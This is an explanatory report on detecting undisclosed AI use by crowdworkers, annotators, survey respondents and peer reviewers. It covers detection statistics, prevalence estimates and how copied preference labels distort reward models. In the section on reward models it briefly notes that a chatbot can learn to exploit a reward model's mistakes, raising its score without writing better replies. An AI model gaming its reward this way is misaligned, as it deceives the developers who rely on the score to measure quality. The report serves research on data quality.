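# Detecting undisclosed AI use by human annotators and reviewers

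## What counts as undisclosed AI use, and the measurement ideas needed to detect it

Undisclosed AI use in annotation, survey research and peer review means submitting a language model's work as one's own judgement without telling whoever asked for it. The term "workers" here includes crowdworkers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, contracted annotators, survey respondents and scientists who review papers. The requester is the researcher or organisation that sets the task. Survey researchers want to know what people think, conferences want experts to assess their submissions, and AI developers want human-feedback data, which are the labels, ratings, comparisons and written critiques they use to train and evaluate models.

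*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline of the last kind, which the chip company NVIDIA used to collect some 40,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. A contractor reads a conversation and two candidate replies to its last message, picks one of six grades running from "the first is much better" to "the second is much better", and justifies the choice in 10 to 50 words. Three to five contractors judge each pair independently. NVIDIA keeps the three grades that agree most, averages them, and trains a reward model on the result. A reward model is a program that predicts which reply people would prefer, and its predictions are used to train a chatbot. Contractors may search the web but may not use language models.

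A contractor who ignores that last rule can paste the conversation and both replies into a chatbot, ask which is better, and copy out the grade and the reason. Another might grade the replies honestly and have the chatbot write only the reason. In both cases, NVIDIA receives a number and a sentence or two. Averaging the grades gives little protection, because if three of five contractors consult the same chatbot, their grades will tend to agree, and a filter that drops outliers may remove the two contractors who read the replies themselves.

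### Four cases

In AI substitution, a model produces the answer and the worker submits it. In AI assistance, the worker still forms the judgement, but a model helps with part of the job, such as explaining an unfamiliar line of code or tidying a sentence. Some cases fit neither category clearly, such as a contractor comparing two replies who leans towards the first, asks a chatbot and then switches to the second. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner et al., 2025) describes a continuum of automation without clear cutoffs. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) counts any written survey answer composed with a model's help as AI use, because researchers cannot tell whether the model generated the answer or polished it. Prevalence figures based on this definition therefore combine substitution and assistance.

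A browser agent, a program that reads web pages, clicks and types by itself, can complete the whole task after one instruction. This is the most complete form of substitution, but it deserves separate treatment because it leaves different traces. The Claude agent that Xu and Malkin tested in February 2026 filled in forms without triggering keyboard or paste events. They ran three commercial agents 90 times each on versions of a survey about drones. Claude finished 35 runs, Perplexity 28 and Gemini none. In some runs, the agent refused because the survey was meant to collect a real person's opinion. Such refusals offer little protection, since workers can also use open-source agents.

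Workers can give low-effort answers without using AI. They clicked at random and typed filler long before chatbots existed, and they still do. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk respondents, 29.4% of the responses were low-effort, such as a bare "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

Random clicking and copying a model's answers both deprive the requester of human judgement, but they distort a dataset in different ways. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a lazy worker as someone who reports a real judgement with some probability and otherwise reports either noise or a model's answer. Copied answers can pass for consensus because they agree with each other, whereas noise agrees with other workers' answers only by chance.

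A worker may also both use AI and answer carelessly. In Xu and Malkin's survey, respondents whose pasting or own admission suggested AI use got a multiple-choice comprehension question right 67.4% of the time, against 90.9% for everyone else, although every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. The researchers guess that some of these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Signs of carelessness are therefore weak evidence about AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers in their own data named unusually fast completion as a signal. They treat speed as a sign of low effort, whatever its cause.

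### The rule decides what is a violation

Reviewers for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, worked under one of two policies in 2026. Policy A forbade language models at every stage. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or draft the critique. ICLR, another such conference, lets reviewers use a model if they disclose it. So a reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem violates Policy A, complies with Policy B, and violates ICLR's policy only if they don't disclose it.

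Annotation projects' rules on AI use vary just as much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), another reward-model project, let annotators consult leading chatbots within written guidelines. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators judge whether an AI agent's action leaks private information. They commit to a judgement before seeing an AI-written comparison, which lists what each response contains without rating it, and may then revise their judgement. Even a strict ban has to specify what it covers. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, encourages web search, and search engines now show AI-written summaries above their links. ICML's Policy A deals with this by exempting inadvertent use through search tools and spelling checkers.

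When a requester sets no rule on AI use, researchers have no shared default to apply. Of the 120 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about this, 14 said AI use is never acceptable in crowdsourcing, and 61 accepted it for some purposes, such as correcting grammar. Another 40 named studies in which they considered it fully appropriate, mainly studies of AI use itself.

Even a perfect check would establish only that a worker used AI. ICML's organisers found 795 reviews that broke Policy A and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had written such reviews, but Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) state in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. When the Skywork team relabelled its objective comparisons, people working with models matched the project's verified labels 87% of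 the time, compared with 81% for people working alone. This gap probably overstates the benefit of using models, because the annotators who made the verified labels were also allowed to use them, but it is enough to show that AI use does not necessarily mean bad work.

Many checks cannot establish that someone used AI. In spring 2026, an economics class at Brown University averaged 95.7 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.06 between the two scores among the 59 students who finished, whereas explanations that don't involve cheating predict roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Chatbot-written midterm answers could explain the weak correlation, but so could a final on substantially different material. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations or identify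 any individual student who cheated.

### Error rates and chance flags

A check scores something observable, such as a typing log or a series of answers, and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. A flag means that a worker or answer looks suspicious, but it does not by itself establish undisclosed AI use.

Suppose 1,000 workers label a dataset, and 100 of them submit a model's answers while the other 900 work honestly. The contamination rate is the share of workers who submit a model's answers, or the share of answers that come from a model. Here it is 10%. A check flags 60 of the 100 workers who used a model and 18 of the 900 honest workers.

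- Sensitivity is the share of AI users that the check flags: 60/100 = 0.60.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest workers that it flags: 18/900 = 0.02. Many papers report specificity instead, which is one minus this rate, or 0.98.

Neither number is the chance that a flagged worker used AI, which also depends on the contamination rate.

Accuracy, the share of all workers whom a check classifies correctly, is a poor substitute for these two. Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020), in *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, induced some students to cheat on a mock exam, so they knew who the cheaters were, and combined 18 indicators to find them. Accuracy was 0.95 and specificity 0.99, but sensitivity was only 0.42. Those figures imply that about 7% of the students cheated, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been about 93% accurate.

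Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. The AUC (area under the curve that plots one against the other) summarises this trade-off across all thresholds as the chance that a score ranks a random AI user as more suspicious than a random honest worker. If two AI users score 9 and 6 and three honest workers score 7, 3 and 2, the AI user ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) cites a convention under which 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable and anything above 0.9 is outstanding. That convention is too generous for accusing people, because a requester who can tolerate very few false accusations needs high sensitivity at a very low false positive rate, which a good AUC does not guarantee.

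A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the worker is honest. Suppose honest workers agree with a certain chatbot on 70% of comparisons, independently from one comparison to the next, and one worker agrees with it on 18 of 20. The p-value is the chance of 18 or more agreements, which is 0.035. This does not mean there is a 3.5% chance that the worker is honest. The p-value also depends heavily on the assumed 70%. An honest worker whose taste is closer to the chatbot's, and who agrees with it 80% of the time, would reach 18 or more with probability 0.21.

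Running many tests produces some false flags by chance. At a threshold of 0.05, a requester who tests 1,000 honest workers should expect about 50 flags. Testing one honest worker in 20 independent ways has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one flag. The Šidák correction, which Xu and Malkin apply to their comparisons, keeps the chance of any false flag among k independent tests at α by setting the threshold for each test to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). For α = 0.05 and 1,000 workers, that threshold is about 0.00005.

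The correction makes the test less sensitive. In the chatbot example, even 20 agreements out of 20 have a p-value of 0.0008, so no worker could be flagged after the correction. Flagging one would take perfect agreement on 28 comparisons. Some checks remain usable at such strict thresholds. ICML's organisers put the family-wise error rate under Policy A, meaning the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole batch, at 0.0001.

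### The item response model

Test designers have a standard way of describing what an honest pattern of right and wrong answers looks like. An item response model gives the chance that a person of a given ability answers an item of a given difficulty correctly. The two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, a is the item's discrimination, and "exp" is the exponential function. Discrimination is how sharply the item separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. For an average person (θ = 0) facing a fairly hard item (b = 1) with a = 1, P = 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. Raising a to 2 lowers this to 0.12, because higher discrimination reduces the chance of a correct answer for anyone whose ability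 is below the item's difficulty.

The model is useful for detection because it gives the probability of a whole pattern of answers. Suppose the same person answers the hard item and an easy one (b = −2), with a = 1 for both. Their probability of getting the easy item right is 0.88. The probability that they get the easy item right and the hard one wrong is 0.64. The reverse has probability 0.03, about one-twentieth as much, although both patterns score one out of two. A person-fit statistic summarizes in one number how unlikely a person's answers are under the model over a full test.

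Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016), in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, used the two-parameter model to look for leaked questions in simulated data. When a tenth of the test takers knew 11 of the 80 questions beforehand, shifts in the item parameters and in the dependence between items identified all 11 (sensitivity 1.0) and wrongly flagged three or four of the other 69 (specificity 0.95). Language models may be detectable in a similar way if they make errors on different items than people do. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that none of 18 models answered enough like people to replace them in trial runs of a test.

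### From exams to annotation

Testing organisations have long faced the same problem as annotation requesters, who cannot be sure that answers come from the person who submitted them. With paper tests, testing organisations had only the answers, so they developed statistics to detect improbable matches between candidates. Computer-based tests also record response times, changed answers and keystrokes. Hao and Fauss, who work at the testing company ETS, survey methods for all of these. The testing field also reports a check's error rates against known cheaters, as AI detection should. Its methods do not always transfer, however, even within education. Ranger and colleagues point out that ordinary university exams have too few candidates to fit an item response model and mix questions from many topics, so results from large standardised tests may not hold there. Annotation differs from those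 tests even more than university exams do.

Many annotation tasks have no right answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons of chatbot replies three days later and preferred the same reply only 68% of the time across 75 comparisons. An item response model needs answers that someone can mark right or wrong, which these tasks don't provide. They also have no direct counterpart to shared mistakes, a classic sign of copying between exam candidates.

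Workers also see different items. Everyone in the Brown class took the same final exam, whereas HelpSteer3-Preference divided its comparisons among more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five judging each one. That is roughly 20 to 30 published comparisons per person. Two annotators picked at random would usually have none in common, so a statistic that compares one worker's answers with another's would have almost no shared items to use.

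The last difference favours the requester, who can query the chatbot a worker copied from, whereas an examiner has to find the person whose answers a student copied. The Brown professor gave ChatGPT his midterm questions, and it produced the same convoluted proof by contradiction that many students had submitted where a short direct argument was standard. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the requester collects a model's answers to the same tasks, called reference model answers, and looks for what workers contribute beyond them. The requester still has to guess which model a worker used and with what prompt, and an honest worker will match any competent model wherever the better reply is obvious.

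## Estimating how many workers already use AI

Estimates of how many paid workers use AI vary widely, even within one project. When Xu and Malkin ran the same drone survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Researchers can seldom confirm which answers came from a model, so they ask workers whether they used AI, run classifiers on the text, log when workers paste text, or go by their own impressions. Journalists also occasionally report dismissals. All of this evidence is indirect. Each kind misses some AI users, and most also wrongly implicate some honest workers.

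### From flags to a rate

The share of workers that a check flags is not the contamination rate. It includes some honest workers and leaves out the AI users whom the check missed. A requester who knows the check's error rates can correct for both. Let p be the contamination rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. AI users make up a share p of the workforce, and the check flags a share s of them. Honest workers make up the remaining 1 − p, and the check flags a share f of them. So

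flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

If a check with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate flags 25% of workers, the true rate of AI use is (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.267, or about 27%. Among 1,000 workers, 267 use AI, and the check flags 213 of them. It also flags 37 of the 733 honest workers, for a total of 250 flags. The formula corrects only the overall rate, so the requester still doesn't know which 37 of the 250 flagged workers are honest. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

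In this example the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but often they don't. If the sensitivity were 50%, the same 25% flagged rate would imply a true rate of 44%. If it were 80% but the false positive rate were 10%, the estimate would drop to 21%. When s and f are close, small errors in the flagged rate become large errors in the estimate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. With a sensitivity of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. The estimate can also be negative, if the flagged rate is lower than the assumed false positive rate. The requester therefore needs error rates from similar workers on the same task, and the AI answers used to measure sensitivity have to resemble the ones workers submit.

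### Classifiers and pasting logs

An early estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. They adapted it from a 2019 experiment on how information is lost as people summarise one another's summaries, and that experiment makes sense only if people write the text. The 44 workers produced 48 summaries of 16 abstracts, and removing two duplicates left 46.

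The researchers found commercial detectors inadequate. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that they had generated with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier, starting from a small language model called e5-base. They used the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 experiment as human examples, since all of them predate ChatGPT. They generated 320 summaries as AI examples by giving ChatGPT the workers' instructions. The classifier was 99% accurate on summaries it had not seen, and 97% accurate when the abstracts were also new to it.

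It rated 21 of the 46 workers' summaries (46%) as more likely AI-written than not, and 15 (33%) had a predicted probability of at least 98%. The published range of 33–46% reflects these two thresholds and does not include sampling error, which is large with so few summaries. The 95% confidence intervals are 20% to 45% for the lower figure and 31% to 61% for the higher one.

The researchers also logged typing and pasting. The classifier did not use these logs, so they provide a separate check on its labels. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human at the stricter threshold. The other 41 involved some pasting, but many workers had pasted from the abstract itself, so Veselovsky and colleagues measured the longest passage each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries this overlap was below 10%, which means the pasted text probably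 came from somewhere else. The classifier labelled 10 of those 13 AI-written.

This is decent evidence that the classifier detected real AI use, but five typed summaries are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of honest summaries would still have a 17% chance of flagging none of the five. The accuracy figures were also measured on unedited ChatGPT output, whereas workers may rewrite what they paste. If error rates of about 2% in each direction held for the workers' summaries, correcting for them would only lower the estimate from 46% to 45%. The result covers one text-heavy task on one platform in mid-2023, and the researchers were unsure how far it generalised.

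The study also shows that counting pastes alone gives a poor estimate, since treating any paste as AI use would have put the rate at 89%. Xu and Malkin note that Rilla and colleagues saw up to 45% of participants copying or pasting, and treat that figure as an upper bound. Even 45% may be too low for a workforce that uses browser agents, which can fill in a form without pasting.

Answers collected before ChatGPT make the false positive rate easier to estimate, because any flag on them is almost certainly a mistake. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used four surveys from 2021 to estimate this rate and compared them with three from 2023 and 2024. They asked each of four OpenAI models whether an answer was AI-generated. The last column below applies the correction to their averages. They could not measure sensitivity in the later surveys,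 so the column assumes it was perfect, which gives the lowest contamination rate consistent with the flags.

| Model used as detector | Flagged, 2021 surveys | Flagged, 2023–24 surveys | Corrected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |

The uncorrected figures for the later surveys range from 31% to 56% and the corrected minimums from 20% to 32%, so the correction removes much of the disagreement between detectors. The true rate could be well above these minimums. For instance, if GPT-3.5 Turbo detected only 60% of AI-written answers, its figures would imply a rate of 45%.

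The false positive rate also varies from one survey to the next, which is a more serious problem that the averages don't show. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 1% in one 2021 survey and 14% in another. It flagged 18% of the answers in a Prolific survey from March 2024. Correcting for false positives changes that figure to at least 17% with the lower rate and at least 5% with the higher one. For a July 2023 survey about energy, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave contradictory results. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 49% of the answers, or at least 45% after correction. GPT-4 flagged 32%, which is below its average false positive rate, so the formula returns a negative number.

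Those energy answers were, on average, less than half as long as the answers from 2021, so the old error rates probably did not carry over. Short answers are generally difficult for text classifiers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that developers design these detectors for long passages rather than for fragments spread across survey fields.

Zhang, Katoh and Pei also tried a stricter method, comparing workers' answers with AI answers they had generated. At the highest similarity threshold, with their simpler prompt, they flagged 0.2% of the earlier answers and 2% of the later ones. These figures are compatible with the higher estimates, because a method that rarely flags human-written text but misses most AI-written text will give a low minimum.

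### Workers' own reports

Asking people whether they use AI avoids having to classify their text. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants recruited from an online research platform reported using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) adds that the researchers surveyed about 800 Prolific users and promised that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About two-thirds said they never used it, a quarter used it sometimes and fewer than 10% used it very frequently.

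The 34% is therefore the share of people who use AI at least some of the time, and the share of answers that involve AI is smaller. If the occasional users (25% of participants) used a chatbot in one survey out of five, and the frequent users (9%) did so in four out of five, AI would be involved in about 12% of answers. The 34% also combines substitution with assistance, though the reason participants gave most often, needing help expressing their thoughts, suggests assistance.

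Self-reports can err in both directions. People who regard AI use as cheating have a reason to deny it, and many participants who said they never used AI described it as cheating. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific respondents admitted using AI on the paid drone survey they had just taken, although the pasting logs suggested that a few had. Yet a third of people on the same platform acknowledged the habit in general. The samples and dates differ, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that the wording of the question matters a great deal. On Mechanical Turk, 39% of respondents to the basic version admitted AI use, but some of them may have ticked the box without reading the question.

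Zulkey reports that users who were newer to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to say they had used AI. These groups may use AI more or may be more candid about it. Either way, a requester who drops everyone who admits AI use will change the make-up of the sample.

### Requesters' impressions

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers in language processing and related fields between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, and 44 of the 100 reported seeing AI-written answers in their data. This 44% is a share of researchers, and it is very weak evidence about the share of workers who use AI, because a researcher would answer "yes" whether they had noticed one AI-written answer or a whole dataset of them. Even if only 1% of workers used AI, a study with 200 workers would have an 87% chance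 of including at least one of them.

Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% reported AI use by workers, a higher share than among those with one to two years. Velutharambath and colleagues take this as a sign that less experienced researchers overlook it, but experienced researchers may also have run more studies where it could occur. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to take the survey. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

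Most of the 44 relied on judgement. Twenty-eight cited a writing style typical of AI, and 19 mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic. Only five used an automatic detector. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI, which is much better evidence than style.

*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) compares researchers' suspicions with a detector's scores. The researchers picked out 49 suspicious survey answers by hand and ran them through Scribbr, a commercial tool, which scored 38 as fully AI-generated, seven as 0% and four in between. They concluded that participants had probably edited the seven that scored 0%, but those answers could equally have been human-written. Agreement on the other 38 is only mild evidence that AI wrote them, because a person and a detector may react to the same polished style. The researchers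 reported scores only for suspicious answers, so these results can't be used to estimate how many AI-written answers looked normal.

### Dismissals at annotation firms

Most of the evidence from companies that collect human-feedback data comes from journalism. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique possible replies. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI in this kind of work.

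Cox obtained instructions for contractors who check other contractors' work. These reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other detector, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable. They may not use AI themselves, even for translation or through the writing assistant Grammarly. They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than a single clue, and keep their reasons for suspicion to themselves, since people who know the signs can hide them more easily. The signs include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very fast completion.

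Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects said that people had lost their positions over AI use, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

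These accounts establish that AI use occurs in work for a leading developer and that firms dismiss people for it, but they do not provide a rate. Cox gives no number of dismissals, and the "more than ten thousand contractors" in an internal document refers to the size of projects, not the number of people checked. Even a precise count of dismissals would not determine the contamination rate. One hundred correct dismissals among 10,000 contractors could mean that 1% used AI and the firm caught all of them, or that 20% did and it caught one in twenty. The count of dismissals also depends on how many suspicions a firm confirms and how many honest people it dismisses by mistake. ICML's 795 reviews are likewise only the violations that its organisers caught. Anonymous contractors can describe what they have seen, but they are not a random sample, and people who know about dismissals have more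 reason to talk to a reporter.

Scale AI, another annotation company, had similar trouble earlier. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, by Landymore, relays a report by *Inc.* magazine on a programme that supplied training data to Google. Internal documents from between March 2023 and April 2024 describe problems with "spam", which included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one team, but the category is too broad for that figure to show how many used AI. Some contractors also returned under a disguised internet connection after the company caught them, so a count of removals could include the same person several times. The company advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a detector of the kind that OpenAI's contractors may not use. Scale AI disputed the report and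 said that it detected and removed spam before delivering data to customers.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates vary partly because they count different things. The self-reported 34% covers people who have ever used AI for open-ended questions, the 2023 figures cover summaries, and the 44% covers researchers. It also matters whether AI use was allowed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* let annotators consult chatbots, so a count of AI use there would not measure undisclosed use.

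Estimates of AI use vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin used the same questions, screening rules and pay on both platforms, and found 8% on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. About two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific respondents did. Some of the 84% may therefore come from a few operators with many accounts, which would make it a poor guide to how ordinary workers behave.

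Tasks differ in how much effort a chatbot saves and how easily a worker can hand them over. Summarising a medical abstract is close to the ideal task to hand over, since the instructions already work as a prompt. Time alone does not explain the differences between estimates, because GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 49% of answers in the Mechanical Turk survey from July 2023 but only 25% in one from June 2024, on a different subject.

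There is little evidence on how pay affects AI use. Only two researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey raised the idea that fair pay and meaningful tasks reduce it. Veselovsky and colleagues and Xu and Malkin both aimed to pay about $15 an hour, so their results don't show how much workers would use AI at $5 or $50. The results also may not apply to the experts recruited by firms such as Mercor, because those experts have different skills and may lose a steady income if a reviewer catches them using AI.

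### The gap in preference labels

All of these estimates concern written answers, but reward models are trained on preference labels, which record workers' choices between replies. Workers make these choices by clicking, which leaves no writing style to classify and requires no pasting. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether their respondents had used AI for the multiple-choice questions, even among those whose written answers looked AI-generated.

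Projects that collect preferences usually look for AI use in the accompanying text. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduces the Community Alignment dataset (2025), describes one such project. The team asked annotators to justify their choices in 28% of cases during the main collection phase, and removed people for repeated poor feedback, copying and pasting, or suspected use of AI to write the justifications. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 annotators for failing several quality or performance checks, but did not report how many of them had used AI. Checking the justifications would miss annotators who let a chatbot choose the reply and then explain the choice in their own words, and would wrongly cast doubt on the sound preference labels of those who choose honestly but have a chatbot write the reason.

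A requester could instead estimate the contamination rate from how often workers agree with a reference model's answers. The algebra is the same as before, with agreement in place of flags. Suppose AI users would match the reference model on 95% of comparisons and honest workers on 70%, and the workforce as a whole matches it on 75%. The estimated contamination rate is (0.75 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 20%. But if honest workers really match the model 73% of the time, the estimate falls to 9%, and if they match it 65% of the time, it rises to 33%. The requester would have to know honest workers' agreement rate to within a point or two, on the same kind of comparisons and with the same model. The requester could measure this by having a random sample of the workforce label some of the comparisons under supervision.

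## Judging how much it harms human-feedback data

How much harm copied preference labels do depends on how a reward model turns thousands of separate choices into one measure of quality.

### How labels become a reward model

A reward model reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score. Nobody can give it the correct scores, because workers record only which of two replies they prefer. Developers therefore need a formula that connects scores with choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

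P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. This is the item response formula with a discrimination of 1 and the two scores in place of ability and difficulty. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the workers' recorded choices as probable as possible. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives the loss for each labelled pair as −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the worker's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen reply 2 points below. If 60% of workers choose reply A over reply B, the total loss is smallest when A scores ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, points above B.

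Developers then train a chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that the reward model is the only stand-in for human values at that stage. The chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, raising its score without writing better replies.

Most pairs have only a few labels, so a real reward model learns from features that recur across thousands of pairs, such as length, tone or the amount of hedging, rather than fitting each pair separately. Random clicking favours no feature, so with enough data it has little effect on which replies score higher. But if a chatbot tends to choose longer replies, every worker who copies it adds labels that favour length, and the reward model learns this bias as if it were a human preference.

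### Higher agreement, worse measurement

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B. Two people picked at random both choose A with probability 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. Now suppose 30% of the workers copy a chatbot that picks A. A's share of the votes rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%, and agreement rises to 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%. A requester who uses agreement to measure quality will conclude that the data improved by 8 points, even though the estimate of how many people prefer A is now 12 points too high.

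| What 30% of workers do | Share choosing A | Chance that two workers agree | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, like the rest | 60% | 52% | 0.41 |
| Copy a chatbot that picks A | 72% | 60% | 0.94 |
| Copy a chatbot that picks B | 42% | 51% | −0.32 |
| Click at random | 57% | 51% | 0.28 |

If some annotators click randomly, the gap between replies A and B shrinks, but A stays ahead. If they instead copy a chatbot that picks A, the gap more than doubles, and the reward model learns a mild preference as a strong one. If the chatbot picks B, the majority switches to B, while agreement on that item hardly changes. Over many similar items, average agreement would still rise to about 55% if the chatbot picked the less popular reply half the time.

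Close comparisons are the most vulnerable. If a share m of people prefer A and the chatbot picks B, the majority reverses once the chatbot supplies more than 1 − 0.5/m of the answers. The threshold is 17% when 60% of people prefer A and 44% when 90% do. A dataset can therefore be wrong on contested comparisons even if it looks sound on the obvious ones, where a requester hardly needs people.

Copying also weakens the protection a requester gets from asking several workers. Suppose each worker picks the generally preferred reply 70% of the time. If five workers judge independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. If two of them instead copy the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 78%. If three copy it, the chatbot's choice always wins and accuracy falls to 70%, the same as asking one worker. Workers who copy different chatbots are still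 only partly independent. Zhang and colleagues call model answers "cheap signals" because they take little effort to get, and note that they can correlate more strongly than workers' careful judgements do.

Preference data are noisy even without AI use. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, a human-labelled dataset that predates ChatGPT, and 48% in SHP, another human dataset. For PKU-SafeRLHF, which people and models labelled together, the estimate is 1.4%. These estimates don't establish that a contamination rate of 10% or 20% is minor by comparison, because they can include honest disagreement between people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether to treat such disagreement as noise or as a signal. A low estimate may also mean only that the labels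 are consistent, and labels copied from a model are consistent too.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that chatbots turn out substantially worse when their reward models are trained on noisy preferences. It identifies unreliable pairs partly by their high loss, which means that the reward model struggles to fit them. This method should catch random clicks, but labels copied from one chatbot follow a regular pattern that a reward model can easily learn. An automatic filter of this kind would probably keep the copied labels and might discard honest minority judgements instead.

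### What happens when annotators see a model's answer

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), in which some annotators of a subjective task saw model suggestions. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Prolific workers chose which of 20 themes applied to each excerpt, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form. The full study, which added conversations from Boston and a second model, Llama 3.1, collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators.

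The crowd chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had assigned when it saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when it did, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The share chosen by all five annotators rose proportionally more, from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's themes in advance.

The shift was large enough to change a substantive conclusion. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which people had based their vaccine decisions on data, making it the rarest of the personal motivations. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which tied it for second most common. A health department reading the second set of labels might put more effort into publishing statistics.

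The annotators who saw suggestions took at least as long as the unaided group, though this may be because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They failed comprehension checks about as often and felt more confident in their answers. A worker who consults a chatbot can therefore be attentive and sincere, yet feel sure of an answer they would not have reached alone.

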